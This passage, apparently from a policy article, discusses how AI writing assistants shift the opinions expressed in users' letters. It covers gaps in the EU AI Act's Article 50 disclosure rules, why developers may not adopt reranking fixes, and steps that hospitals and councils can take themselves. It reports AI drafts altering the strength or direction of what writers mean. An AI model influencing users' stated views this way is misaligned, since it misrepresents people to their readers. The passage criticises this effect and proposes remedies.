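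The Act's disclosure rules do little about suggestions either. Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, but exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user provided. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A resident writing to her council in a private capacity has no such duty. Even when text is labelled, readers can't tell from the label in which direction the AI influenced it.

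### Who would pay for the remedy

A company that adopted reranking would have to generate ten paragraphs to show one, and its users would like that paragraph less. A faithful letter benefits its readers most, and they are not the company's customers. For these reasons, Röttger and colleagues doubt that developers will act. Writers say they dislike seeming more extreme, so a company could offer a setting that preserves the strength of their opinions. But few writers edited their paragraphs after a warning, so few might turn it on.

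Employers have more reason to act when they are responsible for what their staff send. A hospital that buys drafting software has bargaining power that an individual patient lacks. It can require the supplier to test whether the drafts change doctors' advice, and it can switch the feature off for urgent symptoms.

Organisations that receive letters can also protect themselves without waiting for software companies. A council could ask residents to rate their support for closing Mill Street from 0 to 100 before they write anything. This would record their level of support before any AI draft could influence it, and the council could then read the letters for their reasons.
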